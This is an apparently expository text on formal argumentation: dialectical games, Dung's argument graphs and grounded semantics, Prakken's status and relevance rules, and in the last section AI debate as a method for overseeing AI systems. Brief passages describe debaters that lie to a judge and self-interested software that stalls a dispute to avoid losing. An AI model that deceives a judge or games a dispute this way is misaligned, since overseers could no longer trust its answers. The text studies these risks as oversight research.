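Krabbe finds a model of such a contest in Aristotle's *Topics*. A questioner tries to refute an answerer's chosen thesis, using premises that the answerer grants. The answerer should grant any premise that is more acceptable and more familiar than the conclusion it supports, even if this helps the questioner refute the thesis, and should refuse all others. The two compete over the thesis, but they share the task of producing a good argument.

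Krabbe gives two reasons for keeping the competition. First, people will be more willing to discuss a view they want to defend, and less likely to turn to other kinds of struggle, if they have a chance of winning. Second, he cites Marta Wlodarczyk's suggestion that the wish to win can lead each side to do its part of the shared task better, as long as that task comes first. The reward for winning can be small. Under rules that Krabbe wrote with Else Barth in 1982, the loser must say that the other party won by rational means, and the winner may announce the loser's defeat only if they add that the loser also argued rationally.

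A harder objection is that a duty to concede rewards skill over truth. In pragma-dialectics, a defence is conclusive if the present opponent can find nothing more to question, even if a sharper opponent could. Suppose Ben's message was about the concert tickets and the £500 was a gift, but he forgets to say so. He must then retract his doubt, even though the claim is false. Skilful players can also make such lapses more likely. Aristotle advised questioners to hide where their questions were leading, for instance by asking for premises out of order or adding irrelevant points.

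Having outsiders name the winner does not remove the problem. In a poll of 1,342 people after a Dutch election debate in 2006, Wouter Bos beat Jan Peter Balkenende by 50% to 46%. But a jury in the studio chose Balkenende because he had seemed more confident.

The main reply is that a concession settles less than it seems to. The duty to concede arises only after the opponent has had every opportunity to question the case, and it holds only given the premises and tests the parties agreed on. Van Eemeren and Grootendorst hold that no dispute is ever settled for good, so Ben can reopen the matter when he remembers the tickets. If Wlodarczyk is right, Ben's wish to win also makes him more likely to look for the flaw.

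This reply works best when the two sides are about equally skilled and can return to the question later. It is weaker in court, where Ben would need grounds for an appeal, and having thought of a better argument too late may not count as grounds.

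## How do attacks between arguments settle which claim stands?

Under the closing rule of pragma-dialectics, a proponent can win because the opponent failed to think of a good objection. Logicians remove this luck by considering all available objections and answers together. They start with a list of arguments and a record of which attack which, and use only these to work out which arguments stand.

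### Argument graphs

Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, set out to make precise the old saying that whoever has the last word laughs best. His argument graph consists of a set of arguments and a set of pairs (A, B), each meaning that A attacks B. He ignores what the arguments contain, so the theory applies to legal arguments, medical diagnoses or an exchange of emails.

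Prakken distinguishes three ways to defeat an argument, which the dispute about Paul's car can illustrate.

- Rebutting means arguing for the opposite conclusion. Olga rebuts Paul's argument from the airbag when she says that the car is not safe because its top speed is very high.
- Undercutting means arguing that the premises do not support the conclusion. Paul agrees that the newspapers reported faulty airbags, but says that newspapers are a poor source on technical matters.
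- Attacking a premise means denying one of the reasons given. Olga would do this if she said that the car has no airbag.

The strength of the arguments can also matter. If two arguments rebut each other and are equally strong, each defeats the other. If one is stronger, only that one defeats the other. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, notes that many fields have their own standards of strength and that people often argue about the standards themselves. A graph takes the results of these comparisons as given. Dung calls the graph's links attacks, but the rest of this section calls them defeats.

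### Accepting and rejecting arguments step by step

Grounded semantics is the most cautious standard rule for deciding which arguments to accept. It works as follows.

1. Accept every argument that nothing defeats.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument defeats.
3. Accept every argument whose defeaters are all rejected.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

Any argument left over is undecided. Prakken calls the accepted arguments justified, the rejected ones overruled and the undecided ones defensible.

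Dung states the rule with a function F. For any set of arguments S, F(S) contains each argument A that S defends, meaning that S includes a defeater of every argument that defeats A. In a finite graph, one starts from the empty set ∅ and applies F repeatedly until the result stops growing. The final set is the grounded extension. Every graph has exactly one, although it may be empty.

Suppose Paul and Olga have put forward three arguments.

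- A: the car is safe, since it has an airbag.
- B: an airbag does not make a car safe, since newspapers report airbags going off without cause.
- C: the newspaper reports prove nothing, since newspapers are unreliable on technical matters.

C defeats B, and B defeats A. Nothing defeats C, so F(∅) = {C}. C defeats B, the only objection to A, so F({C}) = {A, C}. Applying F again adds nothing, so A and C are justified and B is overruled. C restores A even though C is not about Paul's car.

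In a standard example of a tie, one argument is that US President Richard Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and the other is that he was not a pacifist because he was a Republican. Each defeats the other, so neither is free of defeaters and F(∅) = ∅. The construction stops immediately and leaves both arguments undecided.

A third argument can break a tie between two others. In Dung's example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government for refusing to recognise his own. The second replies that the first speaker's government refuses recognition too, so neither argument prevails. The first speaker then says that the other government is a terrorist one, which would justify his side's refusal. If nobody answers this, it defeats the reply, and his original argument is justified again.

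Other rules are less cautious. Someone could reasonably accept the Quaker argument and reject the Republican one, do the reverse, or leave both undecided. In each of these positions, they would be consistent and have a reason for everything they accept or reject. Caminada's *Argumentation Semantics as Formal Discussion* explains that grounded semantics picks out the arguments accepted in every such position, which are the ones a reasonable person has to accept. Dung's "preferred" semantics can be used to find the arguments a reasonable person may accept, and either argument about Nixon qualifies.

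### The same test as a game

Logicians also express grounded semantics as a game between a proponent and an opponent. The proponent states an argument, and the players then take turns, each of whom must put forward an argument that defeats the previous one. A player who cannot move loses. Only the opponent may repeat an argument. The proponent's first argument is justified exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy, meaning a way to win whatever the opponent plays.

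In the chain, the proponent states A, the opponent answers with B, and the proponent answers with C. The opponent has no reply and loses. The opponent had no other move at any point, so the proponent has a winning strategy for A. If the proponent starts with B instead, the opponent answers with C and the proponent loses at once. The game therefore gives the same verdicts as the construction.

In the Nixon example, the proponent states the Quaker argument and the opponent replies with the Republican one. Only the Quaker argument defeats that reply, and the proponent may not repeat it, so he loses. He also loses if he starts with the Republican argument. Without the ban on repetition, the players could exchange the same two arguments forever.

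Prakken describes another version of the game, in which each of the proponent's replies must defeat the opponent's argument without being defeated by it in return. This strictness rule also settles the Nixon case, because the two arguments defeat each other. But some games can still go on forever. If B defeats A, C defeats B and A defeats C, the players can repeat these arguments in a cycle. Prakken therefore mentions an optional ban on repetition. The ban does not change which arguments are justified, since the proponent does not win an endless game anyway.

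The construction and the game agree on every finite graph. If an argument is accepted, all its defeaters are rejected, and each of them has a defeater that was accepted in an earlier round. The proponent can always reply with one of these. Each of his replies was accepted in an earlier round than the one before, so he never repeats himself and eventually reaches an argument that nothing defeats.

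If an argument is not accepted, at least one of its defeaters is not rejected, and the opponent plays that defeater. No accepted argument defeats it, so the proponent can reply only with another argument that is not accepted, and the opponent can answer in the same way. The proponent runs out of arguments first because he may not repeat any.

Winning this game once does not prove that an argument is justified, because the opponent may have played badly. Suppose A and B both defeat F, A also defeats B, and nothing defeats A. If the proponent states F and the opponent replies with B, the proponent plays A and wins. The opponent would have won by replying with A instead.

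### Why a tie counts against the proponent

The proponent loses the Nixon game because he carries the burden of proof. Prakken explains that the opponent's arguments only have to cast doubt, while the proponent's have to overcome it. Anna is in the same position when the judge thinks a loan and a gift are equally likely. The proponent's loss does not prove that Nixon was not a pacifist, because someone arguing for that claim would lose too.

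The result is different if neither player carries the burden. In *Winning by Numbers*, Bowers, Caminada and Ludäscher analyse a game on the same graphs in which either player may repeat moves and an endless game is a draw. They prove that an argument is undecided under grounded semantics exactly when the game starting from it is a draw under best play. They also show how to label all the arguments in time proportional to the number of arguments and defeats, which is useful for software that computes verdicts from argument graphs.

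A tie can favour the person defending a claim. Caminada describes a game for preferred semantics that resembles Socratic questioning. The defender only has to show that his position is reasonable, and the questioner tries to lead him into a contradiction. The defender may repeat himself, but the questioner may not. If the defender says that Nixon was a pacifist, the questioner asks why he rejects the Republican argument. He cites the Quaker argument again, she has no new question, and he wins. He would also win if he defended the opposite view. A tie is therefore a failure if the defender must show that others have to agree with him, but not if he only has to show that he may hold his view.

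### Games in which the opponent concedes

In the basic grounded game, the opponent loses when she runs out of arguments, without ever saying that she accepts anything. Caminada and Podlaszewski added explicit concessions in *Grounded Semantics as Persuasion Dialogue*. They modelled their game on Mackenzie's DC, with moves for claiming, asking why, giving reasons and conceding. Their opponent is as sceptical as possible and concedes only when her earlier concessions require her to.

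Caminada's *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics* sets out to correct two faults in this game. The proponent had to list the objections to his own argument, and he could lose with a justified argument if the opponent asked her questions in an awkward order. For example, suppose A defeats B, B defeats C, C defeats D, and both B and D defeat E. E is justified, and to defend it the proponent must say that B and D both fail. If the opponent asks about D, he cites C. If she then asks about C, he needs to say that B fails, but the rules forbid him to rely on a point that he has raised and she has not yet accepted.

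In Caminada's replacement, the Grounded Discussion Game, the opponent raises the objections. The game has four moves.

| Move | Who makes it | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| "X has to be the case" | Proponent | It is the first move, or the opponent has just said that Y can be the case and X defeats Y |
| "Y can be the case" | Opponent | Y defeats the proponent's most recent argument that she has not conceded; she has not retracted Y; and the last move in the game was not also of this kind |
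| Concede X | Opponent | The proponent has said that X has to be the case; she has retracted every argument that defeats X; and she has not already conceded X |
| Retract Y | Opponent | She has said that Y can be the case; she has conceded at least one argument that defeats Y; and she has not already retracted Y |

Neither player may put forward an argument while a concession or retraction is available. The game also ends as soon as any argument appears twice in moves of the first two kinds, whoever made them. The proponent wins if the opponent has conceded the proponent's first argument by the end. Otherwise, the opponent wins.

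The chain about the car now takes six moves.

| Move | What happens | Why the move is available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proponent: A has to be the case | It is the first move |
| 2 | Opponent: B can be the case | B defeats A |
| 3 | Proponent: C has to be the case | C defeats B |
| 4 | Opponent concedes C | Nothing defeats C, so she has no objection to retract first |
| 5 | Opponent retracts B | She has conceded C, which defeats B |
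| 6 | Opponent concedes A | She has retracted B, the only argument that defeats A |

The opponent must concede at steps 4, 5 and 6 because she has no other legal move. In Walton and Krabbe's permissive game, Black could avoid conceding a claim by retracting a premise she had granted. Here the opponent cannot take back a concession, and she can resist C only if the graph contains an argument against it.

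In the Nixon example, the proponent says that the Quaker argument has to be the case, and the opponent says that the Republican argument can be the case. The proponent's only reply is to repeat the Quaker argument. This repetition ends the game before the opponent has conceded anything, so the proponent loses.

Unlike in the basic game, a single win proves that an argument is justified. Caminada shows that grounded semantics accepts everything the opponent has conceded at any stage and rejects everything she has retracted. A single loss doesn't prove that the argument is unjustified, because the proponent may have chosen a poor reply. If his argument is justified, he can guarantee a win by always choosing the available reply that the step-by-step construction accepts earliest.

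With this strategy, the discussion game takes two moves for each argument it uses. A winning strategy in the basic game can be far larger, because it must include a separate line of play for each combination of objections. Caminada describes a family of graphs in which the number of lines keeps doubling as the graphs grow. For one with 44 arguments, the basic game needs 2,048 lines of play, while the discussion game needs 88 moves. The discussion game is therefore more practical for his intended use, in which a computer explains its advice to a doctor who can raise objections.

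### Fixed arguments and live disputes

All these games test what follows from a fixed set of arguments. Caminada says they identify what someone can defend in rational discussion, which is not the same as what is true. An argument with a false premise can still be justified if nothing in the graph disputes that premise.

In a live dispute, people add arguments as they go, so each verdict holds only for what they have said so far. Suppose Olga now says that the car is not safe because its top speed is very high. If her argument and A are equally strong, they defeat each other, and A changes from justified to undecided. If Paul answers that people can drive fast cars slowly, he defeats her new argument and A is justified again.

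The players may also know different things. Caminada's games assume that the players share the same information. He notes that players with private information would need further rules because they learn from each other during the discussion. Grossi and van der Hoek, in *Uncertainty in Abstract Argument Games*, study the grounded game when the players are unsure which arguments defeat which. They argue that this uncertainty helps model the strategies people use in real arguments.

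Prakken proposes two tests for the rules of a live dispute. The rules are sound if the proponent wins only when the players' statements so far justify his first argument. They are fair if, once those statements justify that argument, the proponent can go on to win as long as nobody adds new information. Prakken found that rules that work well for a fixed set of arguments can fail both tests.

For example, a rule that allows only one reply to each argument can be unsound. Suppose Olga answers Paul's airbag argument with the newspaper reports, and he replies with a scientific study that defeats her answer. But according to the same study, his model's airbag is dangerous. This gives her a better objection to his original argument, but she has already used her one reply to it. Paul wins, although what they have said no longer justifies his claim. If the set of arguments had been fixed, she would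 have had the better objection from the start.

A looser rule lets players go back and try a different reply, but only within the current line of argument. This can be unfair. Suppose the opponent attacks the proponent's claim with an argument from b. The proponent answers with c, and the opponent defeats c with d. He then tries a different answer to b, using her own statement d, and she defeats it with e, which is a reason to think d false. But e also undermines her earlier use of d against c, so his first answer succeeds and his claim is justified. Yet he cannot win, because the rule does not let him return to the earlier line and use e there.

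Prakken's solution is to let either player return to any earlier argument if a new reply to it would change the status of the original claim. He proves that the resulting rules are sound and fair, and later developed the idea into a full framework for dialogue.

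## Who is winning when nobody concedes?

In a pure persuasion dialogue, a player loses only by conceding, and Prakken observed in 2005 that it is hard to force a player to concede. Players can nearly always find another argument, because they learn from each other during the dialogue, look things up and ask other people. A player with no argument left can still challenge a premise. Real disputes therefore tend to end when the parties agree to stop or somebody stops them, and a stubborn player can hold out until then.

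His solution is a rule that determines who is winning at every point in the dispute, using only the record of who has answered whom. A player can be winning even if nobody has been persuaded. Some later systems don't use this rule. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, for example, still requires the loser to concede. A later section describes its experiments.

### Attacking and surrendering replies

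In Prakken's framework, every move after the first must reply to one earlier move by the other player, though not necessarily the latest. Each reply either attacks that move or surrenders to it.

| Move | Attacking replies | Surrendering replies |
|---|---|---|
| claim φ | why φ | concede φ |
| why φ | an argument for φ | retract φ |
| φ since S | why ψ, where ψ is one of the premises in S; or a counterargument that defeats the argument | concede one of the premises; or concede φ |
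| concede φ | none | none |
| retract φ | none | none |

Nobody can reply to a concession or retraction, because it ends that line of the dispute. A player may reply to the same move several times, even much later, but may not give the same reply twice. A player who has conceded or retracted on a point cannot then attack on that point. If Olga concedes that the car has an airbag, she can no longer ask Paul to prove it, but she can still dispute his argument in other ways.

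In the most permissive version, which Prakken calls a liberal dialogue, either player may speak at any time after the first two moves. Commitments do not restrict what they may say.

### The status rule

Every move except a concession or retraction is either "in" or "out". A move is in if one of these conditions holds:

1. The other player has surrendered to it.
2. Every attacking reply to it is out.

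A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it or if every attacking reply to it is out. Otherwise it is out. A move that nobody has answered is in, because it has no attacking replies. A player surrenders to an argument only by conceding its conclusion, so a player can concede one premise and still attack another. The proponent is currently winning if the first move is in; otherwise the opponent is.

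The second condition works much like the step-by-step construction for grounded semantics in the previous section. But the status rule applies to moves in a conversation, so a "why?" can make an argument "out" just as a counterargument can.

Suppose the proponent claims p and the opponent asks why. Her challenge is unanswered, so it is in and his claim is out. He must now attack her challenge or remain the current loser, which Prakken calls a burden to attack. If he answers "p since q", her challenge is out, his claim is in, and the burden passes to her, just as the tactical burden moves between Anna and Ben. An advocate has to estimate how a court would decide if the hearing ended now, but anyone can work out the current winner of a dialogue from the transcript.

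The rule also settles the version of the car dispute in which Paul withdraws nothing. Olga's last remark, that the car is unsafe because its top speed is very high, is unanswered and therefore in. Paul's airbag argument is therefore out, even though he has answered her point about the newspapers. That argument was his only answer to her first question, "why is your car safe?", so her question is in, his original claim is out, and Olga is winning.

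### A ten-move example

Prakken illustrates the rule with a ten-move dispute about statements labelled p, q, r and so on. The table replaces his letters with statements from another conversation about Paul's car. P marks Paul's moves and O marks Olga's.

| Move | Replies to | What the player says | Status after O10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | – | The car is safe (p), since its airbag works (q) and its brakes are good (r) | Out, because O8 is in |
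| O2 | P1 | Why think the airbag works? | Out, because P5 is in |
| P3 | O2 | It works, since the warning light is off (s) | Out, because O4 is in |
| O4 | P3 | Why think the light is off? | In, because it has no reply |
| P5 | O2 | The airbag works, since a garage tested it (s′) | In, because it has no reply |
| O6 | P1 | Why think the brakes are good? | Out, because P7 is in |
| P7 | O6 | They are good, since they are new (t) | In, because it has no reply |
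| O8 | P1 | The car is not safe, since its top speed is very high (u) | In, because P9 is out |
| P9 | O8 | Its top speed is not very high, since it has a speed limiter (v) | Out, because O10 is in |
| O10 | P9 | Why think it has a limiter? | In, because it has no reply |

We find the winner by working back from the unanswered moves to the first move. O10 has no reply, so it is in. It attacks P9, so P9 is out. P9 is the only attack on O8, so O8 is in. O8 attacks P1, so P1 is out and Paul is losing, although he has not conceded or retracted anything.

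Paul has answered Olga's other two attacks on P1. His point about the warning light failed, but the garage test answered her question about the airbag. To keep a move in, a player must defeat every attack on it, but one successful reply is enough to defeat an attack. As Prakken says of his version, the proponent has made the right arguments but is losing because he has not defended all their premises.

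Suppose Paul now says that the car has a limiter because its registration papers list one. This reply is in, so O10 is out, P9 is in, O8 is out and P1 is in. Paul becomes the current winner by supporting a statement four steps away from his original claim.

If he instead retracts the statement about the limiter, he surrenders to O10. A move is in if the other player has surrendered to it, so O10 stays in and no other status changes. He also loses the right to answer O10 with evidence later. He is still losing, but he can try another reply to O8, such as asking Olga why she thinks the top speed is very high. Her argument would then be out until she answered, and he would be the current winner without offering any evidence.

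### Why use the moves and not a separate calculation?

The computer scientists Ronald Loui and Gerhard Brewka, and Gordon in his Pleadings Game, instead use a logic to determine the winner. They check whether the information that the players have put forward or agreed on supports the original claim, so the winner has the better case by definition.

Prakken gave several reasons in 2001 for judging who is winning by the moves instead. If the rules already require each reply to defeat the argument it answers, a separate calculation repeats much of the work. People who use software for teaching or mediation may also find a simple rule easier to accept than the output of a theorem prover. And if only the pooled information matters, the players seem to have little reason to follow rules of reply. Having to defeat a particular argument makes them think about why theirs is better.

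The drawback is that the current winner may not be the player who should win under the logic, because the players may have missed an argument that would have changed the result. Anyone who relies on the status rule therefore needs to know when to trust it.

### Keeping to the point

In the ten-move dispute, the lead changes with every move, but liberal dialogues do not require this. After Paul has switched to the garage test, Olga could go back to the warning light and argue that its bulb has blown. This would not change the lead, because her unanswered question has already put Paul's warning-light argument out, and he no longer needs it.

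Prakken therefore defines a stricter type of dialogue in which every reply must be relevant. An attacking reply is relevant if it changes the status of the first move, and so changes who is winning. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same point would have been relevant. After O10, Paul may retract his statement about the limiter, because supporting it would have put him ahead, but not his statement about the warning light, because supporting that would have made no difference.

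Under this rule, Olga cannot argue about the bulb while the garage test is undefeated. If she defeats the garage test and Paul goes back to the warning light, she may raise the bulb then. The rule also prevents a player from conceding the conclusion of an argument and then disputing its premises, since nothing said about the premises could change the argument's status.

Under the accompanying turn rule, the player who is losing must speak, and keeps the turn until he or she is winning. Each turn therefore consists of zero or more surrenders followed by one attack. A player who cannot make the attack has run out of legal moves, and the dialogue ends. Without the turn rule, a dialogue could end too early, because a player who is already ahead has no relevant move to make.

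Relevance here depends only on the structure of the dispute, so an argument could count as relevant even if no court would see the connection between its premise and its conclusion. Prakken's example is "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round".

A drawback of the turn rule is that players cannot raise two objections together. Once Olga has said that newspapers report faulty airbags, she is winning and must stop, even if she also wants to mention the top speed. The rule is awkward in a parliamentary debate, where a speaker cannot reply immediately and has to answer everything in the previous speech.

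Prakken's remedy is weak relevance. He uses the term "winning part" for a set of moves in the dialogue that is enough to put a player ahead. This set contains the first move, every attack on each of the winner's moves in the set, and one successful reply to each of the loser's moves in the set. A player may have several winning parts, for example if two separate objections each defeat the same argument. An attack is weakly relevant if it creates a new winning part for the speaker or removes one of the hearer's.

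Olga can now raise both objections in one turn, because either alone would put her ahead. Paul has to defeat both before he is winning again. His answer to the first does not change who is winning, but it removes one of her winning parts, so the rules allow it. The other player may interrupt as soon as the speaker is ahead, but does not have to. Olga still cannot argue about the blown bulb after Paul has switched to the garage test, because this would neither give her a winning part nor remove his.

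Parsons, McBurney and colleagues (2007), in *On the relevance of utterances in formal inter-agent dialogues*, examined what relevance rules can leave unsaid. They studied dialogues consisting only of arguments and compared three requirements for a new argument:

- It must change the status of the first argument, which is close to Prakken's strict rule.
- It must be connected to the first argument by a chain of attacks.
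- It must be connected to the most recent argument.

If the second requirement is the only restriction, the players can say everything they have to say on the subject, so the outcome is settled in advance unless their knowledge changes during the dialogue. Under either of the others, a dialogue can end while a player still has something to say, so the order of the arguments can matter. For example, if Paul has no answer to the newspaper reports, the strict rule ends the dispute before Olga mentions the top speed. She wins anyway, but the transcript contains only one of her two objections. If someone later found an answer to the newspaper reports, a reader of the transcript could wrongly conclude that Paul's claim was safe from attack.

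Requiring each move to state what it replies to also excludes some useful questioning. Prakken gives the example of a witness who says that the suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student, then whether that day was during the summer holiday, and he says yes to both. She then asks whether all students are away in the summer. Her first two questions do not attack anything, and they would work less well if she had to announce their purpose. Mackenzie's game and the permissive game of Walton and Krabbe have a question move that allows such questioning, but they are worse at keeping players to the subject.

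### Stalling

None of these rules stops a player from challenging one premise after another, as Ben did with Anna's text message. Prakken calls this filibustering. Olga could do the same with Paul's garage test. The ban on repeating a reply would not stop her, because each answer contains a new premise to challenge.

The relevance rule doesn't help either. If Paul has answered all of Olga's other attacks and has no other reason to think the airbag works, each "why?" makes his claim "out" until he answers it, so each challenge is relevant. Olga takes on no commitments by asking, while Paul takes on a new one each time he answers and has to defend it. He can do the same to her when she relies on an argument of her own, for example by asking why she thinks the top speed is very high.

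Under the strict turn rule, whoever made the last attack is always ahead. If a clock stops the exchange after one of Olga's questions, she is the current winner, but one more answer from Paul would have put him ahead, so the result shows little about the quality of their cases. The result is more informative if the losing player has had a fair chance to reply and has nothing relevant left to say.

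In his 2006 review, Prakken notes that a proof that a persuasion dialogue will end is generally possible only if the players must take their premises from a fixed source, such as their own beliefs or background knowledge that neither may dispute. If Paul and Olga agree at the start to accept the garage's records, her questions end when he produces the relevant page. The other remedy Prakken mentions is the referee from an earlier section, who can reverse the burden of proof after a challenge.

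Good manners may be enough to restrain people in an argument. Prakken separates the rules that every discussion or a particular setting needs from conventions, such as not challenging too much or retracting too quickly, and from advice on how to win, such as not surrendering while ahead. Conventions are less likely to restrain self-interested software, which he warned would search every possibility to avoid losing. He was writing about the software agents of the time, thirteen years before Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate.

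Such a search can take a lot of computation if the software is looking for good arguments. *Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) analyses a related game in which each player has a private stock of rules for building arguments. Using a rule makes it public, so the other player can use it too. A player who passes admits defeat. The problem of choosing which argument to play at a given turn is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Asking "why?" requires no such search, so in a game that allows unlimited challenges, a program designed only to avoid losing may find stalling easier than arguing well.

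### Does the current winner have the better case?

Prakken proved in 2005 that, under certain conditions, the current winner is the player with the better case, given what both players have said. His earlier proof covered disputes made up only of arguments. The 2005 proof also covers claims and challenges.

The result depends on which premises are left standing. A premise is left standing if nobody has challenged it. If the speaker has answered a challenge with a further argument, the premises of that argument must be left standing instead. If the challenge is unanswered, or the speaker has retracted the premise, any argument that relies on it no longer counts. In the ten-move dispute, the garage test, the new brakes and the high top speed are left standing, but the warning light and the speed limiter are not.

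Suppose a liberal dialogue is finite, contains no surrenders and is "logically completed", a condition explained below. Then the proponent is the current winner exactly when the dialogue contains an argument for the topic that is justified by the remaining premises under grounded semantics. The result therefore covers both tests from the previous section, soundness and fairness.

Each condition excludes a way for the status rule and the logic to come apart.

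- The dialogue must be finite. In an endless series in which each move attacks the one before, one can consistently label all the odd moves in and all the even moves out, or the reverse, so the rule does not pick a winner.
- There must be no surrenders, because players can give in when they don't have to. If Olga conceded after O10 that the car is safe, P1 would be in even though Paul had not answered her objection.
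- The players must have made every relevant counterargument that anyone could build from the statements in the dialogue, and made it against every argument it defeats. This is what Prakken means by logically completed. He counts only minimal arguments, since players could otherwise go on adding pointless premises forever.

He also assumes that if one argument defeats another, it still defeats it after the players add support for the premises of either. This assumption fails in systems such as the philosopher John Pollock's, where an argument is only as strong as its weakest link.

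The proof of soundness starts with the moves that put the proponent ahead. These include every attack on his moves and one successful reply to each. Prakken removes the challenges and joins each supporting argument to the argument it supports, which leaves a tree of arguments and counterarguments. Because the dialogue is logically completed, the tree contains every counterargument the opponent could have made. The proponent has an answer to each, so the tree gives him a winning strategy in the argument game for grounded semantics. The fairness proof starts from a winning strategy and puts the challenges back.

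Prakken's counterexample shows why the third condition is needed. The proponent puts forward argument A, the opponent attacks it with B, and the proponent defeats B with C. The first move is now "in". But the premises of A and C can be combined to make a new argument, D, which defeats A. The opponent has not noticed D, so the proponent is winning even though the statements in the dialogue do not justify his claim.

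The scientific study from the previous section can have this role. Paul uses it to answer the newspaper reports (C), but it also gives Olga a reason to think his own airbag is dangerous (D). Here the rules let her return to his first argument and raise this objection, and she would then be winning. If she doesn't, Paul is still winning.

Considering only the arguments the players have made does not help. Prakken notes that C and D can be the same argument, in which case the proponent himself states the argument that defeats his original one, and the opponent fails to use it against the original.

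Few real disputes are logically completed, and Prakken acknowledges that the condition is quite strong. Another of his results weakens it for soundness. If the proponent is winning, only one winning part of the dialogue needs to be logically completed, so gaps elsewhere don't matter.

Prakken also considers what happens if the players stop partway and may then use only arguments built from the standing premises. If the proponent can be sure of winning under this restriction, those premises justify his claim. The reverse holds only if the set of standing arguments does not change as the players continue. Suppose Olga has made an objection but has not answered Paul's challenge to one of its premises. Her objection does not currently count, so his claim may be justified. But if she can answer the challenge using something already said, her objection counts again and he may lose. Prakken proves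 similar results for dialogues that follow the strict relevance rule. Some of these results fail if players must also keep their commitments consistent, as in the case where a proponent could not retract a reason he had already replaced.

*Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI* (2020) contains a conjecture that would extend the main result to arguments with unstated premises. In the system it covers, players can fill in the missing parts of an argument or correct a misunderstanding about them. The conjecture is that each argument will have the same status in the dialogue as in the corresponding argument graph, again provided that the participants play "logically perfectly".

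The exclusion of surrenders matters in practice because a retraction affects only one branch of a dialogue. Suppose Paul supports both the airbag and the brakes by saying that the car passed an inspection. Olga challenges the inspection when he uses it for the airbag, so he retracts it there and relies on the garage test instead. But she has not challenged it where he uses it for the brakes, so that argument is still in. He can therefore be the current winner while relying on a statement he has withdrawn. If she challenges it there too, the rules let him argue for it again. Prakken suggests adding a convention that players may support a statement only while they are still committed to it.

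Even if all the conditions hold, the result concerns what follows from the premises left standing, and those premises may be false. A logically completed dialogue contains all the counterarguments that the players could have built from what they said, but it may lack challenges they should have made. Suppose Paul's car has no speed limiter, but he says that its registration papers list one and Olga doesn't question this. His false statement is left standing, and he can win. He can also lose when the car does have a limiter, because he may have lost the papers and have no answer to Olga's challenge.

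## How does AI debate work as a game with a judge?

Prakken's status rule finds a current winner by checking which moves still lack a successful reply. In AI debate, a judge decides who has won. Irving and colleagues set out the basic game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
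4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, so each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, for example to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters learn through self-play, and a model that has learned to predict people's verdicts can judge most of these debates to save human time. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because a debater that has learned to win should open with an answer it can defend.

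Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. The first debater says Alaska, and the second says Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the user's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. The second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one debater resigns because it expects that nothing more it could say would change the judge's mind. The judge's confidence is not a reason to stop, since a judge who had forgotten about passports might have felt sure of Bali after the first two statements.

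If the first debater had instead dropped Alaska and proposed Hawaii, it would have lost. Irving and colleagues admit that this rule would be unnatural between people, who learn from each other as they talk. They assume that fully trained debaters start with their best arguments, so a debater that switches has admitted defeat. Under Prakken's more lenient rules, Olga could leave the newspaper reports unresolved, turn to the car's top speed and win.

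### Why should the honest debater win?

The method's central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this holds for a given kind of question and judge. They hope that, if it does, each debater's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the assumption with a game for people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat, and the judge does not. The honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar, who claims that the picture shows a dog, says that the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also show at the top or bottom of the rectangle. The liar has to keep inventing details that fit the picture. Each debater may reveal one pixel, which cannot be faked. If a debater states a pixel's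 colour and the opponent does not reveal that pixel to disprove the statement, the opponent has in effect admitted that it is true. Mackenzie's DC treats silence in much the same way. The honest debater usually won when Irving and colleagues played the game informally, but they ran no formal experiment.

A debate can be short because it follows only one line of argument. The opponent chooses where to attack, so if a strong opponent cannot find a weak point, the judge has some reason to trust the parts that nobody discussed. A debater can win by exposing one flaw, but a human judge may find this hard to accept if the debater who made the flawed point also made a more moving one.

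This reasoning works only if the opponent can find the flaws. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving imagines a debater who claims that there are no black swans when exactly one exists. An opponent too weak to find that swan can't refute the claim.

### The argument from complexity theory

Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for hope. They replace the human judge with a program H that never makes a mistake but must finish in polynomial time, so its number of steps can grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The table shows which yes-or-no questions q this judge can settle with different amounts of help.

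| Help for the judge | When the answer is yes | Class of questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P |
| One system supplies a statement x | There is an x that makes H accept | NP |
| A second system replies with y | There is an x such that H accepts whatever y is | Σ₂P |
| The two alternate for polynomially many statements | There is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂, and so on, that makes H accept | PSPACE |

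PSPACE is the set of questions that a computer can answer using a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is which player wins a turn-limited game of Go if both play perfectly.

The theorem is that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many statements gives the right answer. The proof uses a textbook result that every PSPACE question can be written in the form in the last row. The first debater chooses a statement at each "there is" in the formula, and the second chooses at each "for every". The first debater therefore has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is yes. The game for grounded semantics also tests a claim by whether its proponent has a winning strategy.

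Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can check a large computation. Suppose the first debater says that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many lie in each half of the range, and it answers 15 and 11. The second debater disputes the 11, because there are only 10 primes between 51 and 100. The first debater must now split that range, and at least one of its new counts must be false, since two true counts would add up to 10. After a few more splits, it is left claiming that a single number, say 99, is prime. The judge finds that 99 is 9 × 11 and rules against the first debater. If the first debater had said 25 and given true counts throughout, its opponent would have had nothing false to dispute. For the primes up to a billion, about 30 splits are enough, and the judge only has to check some sums and test one number.

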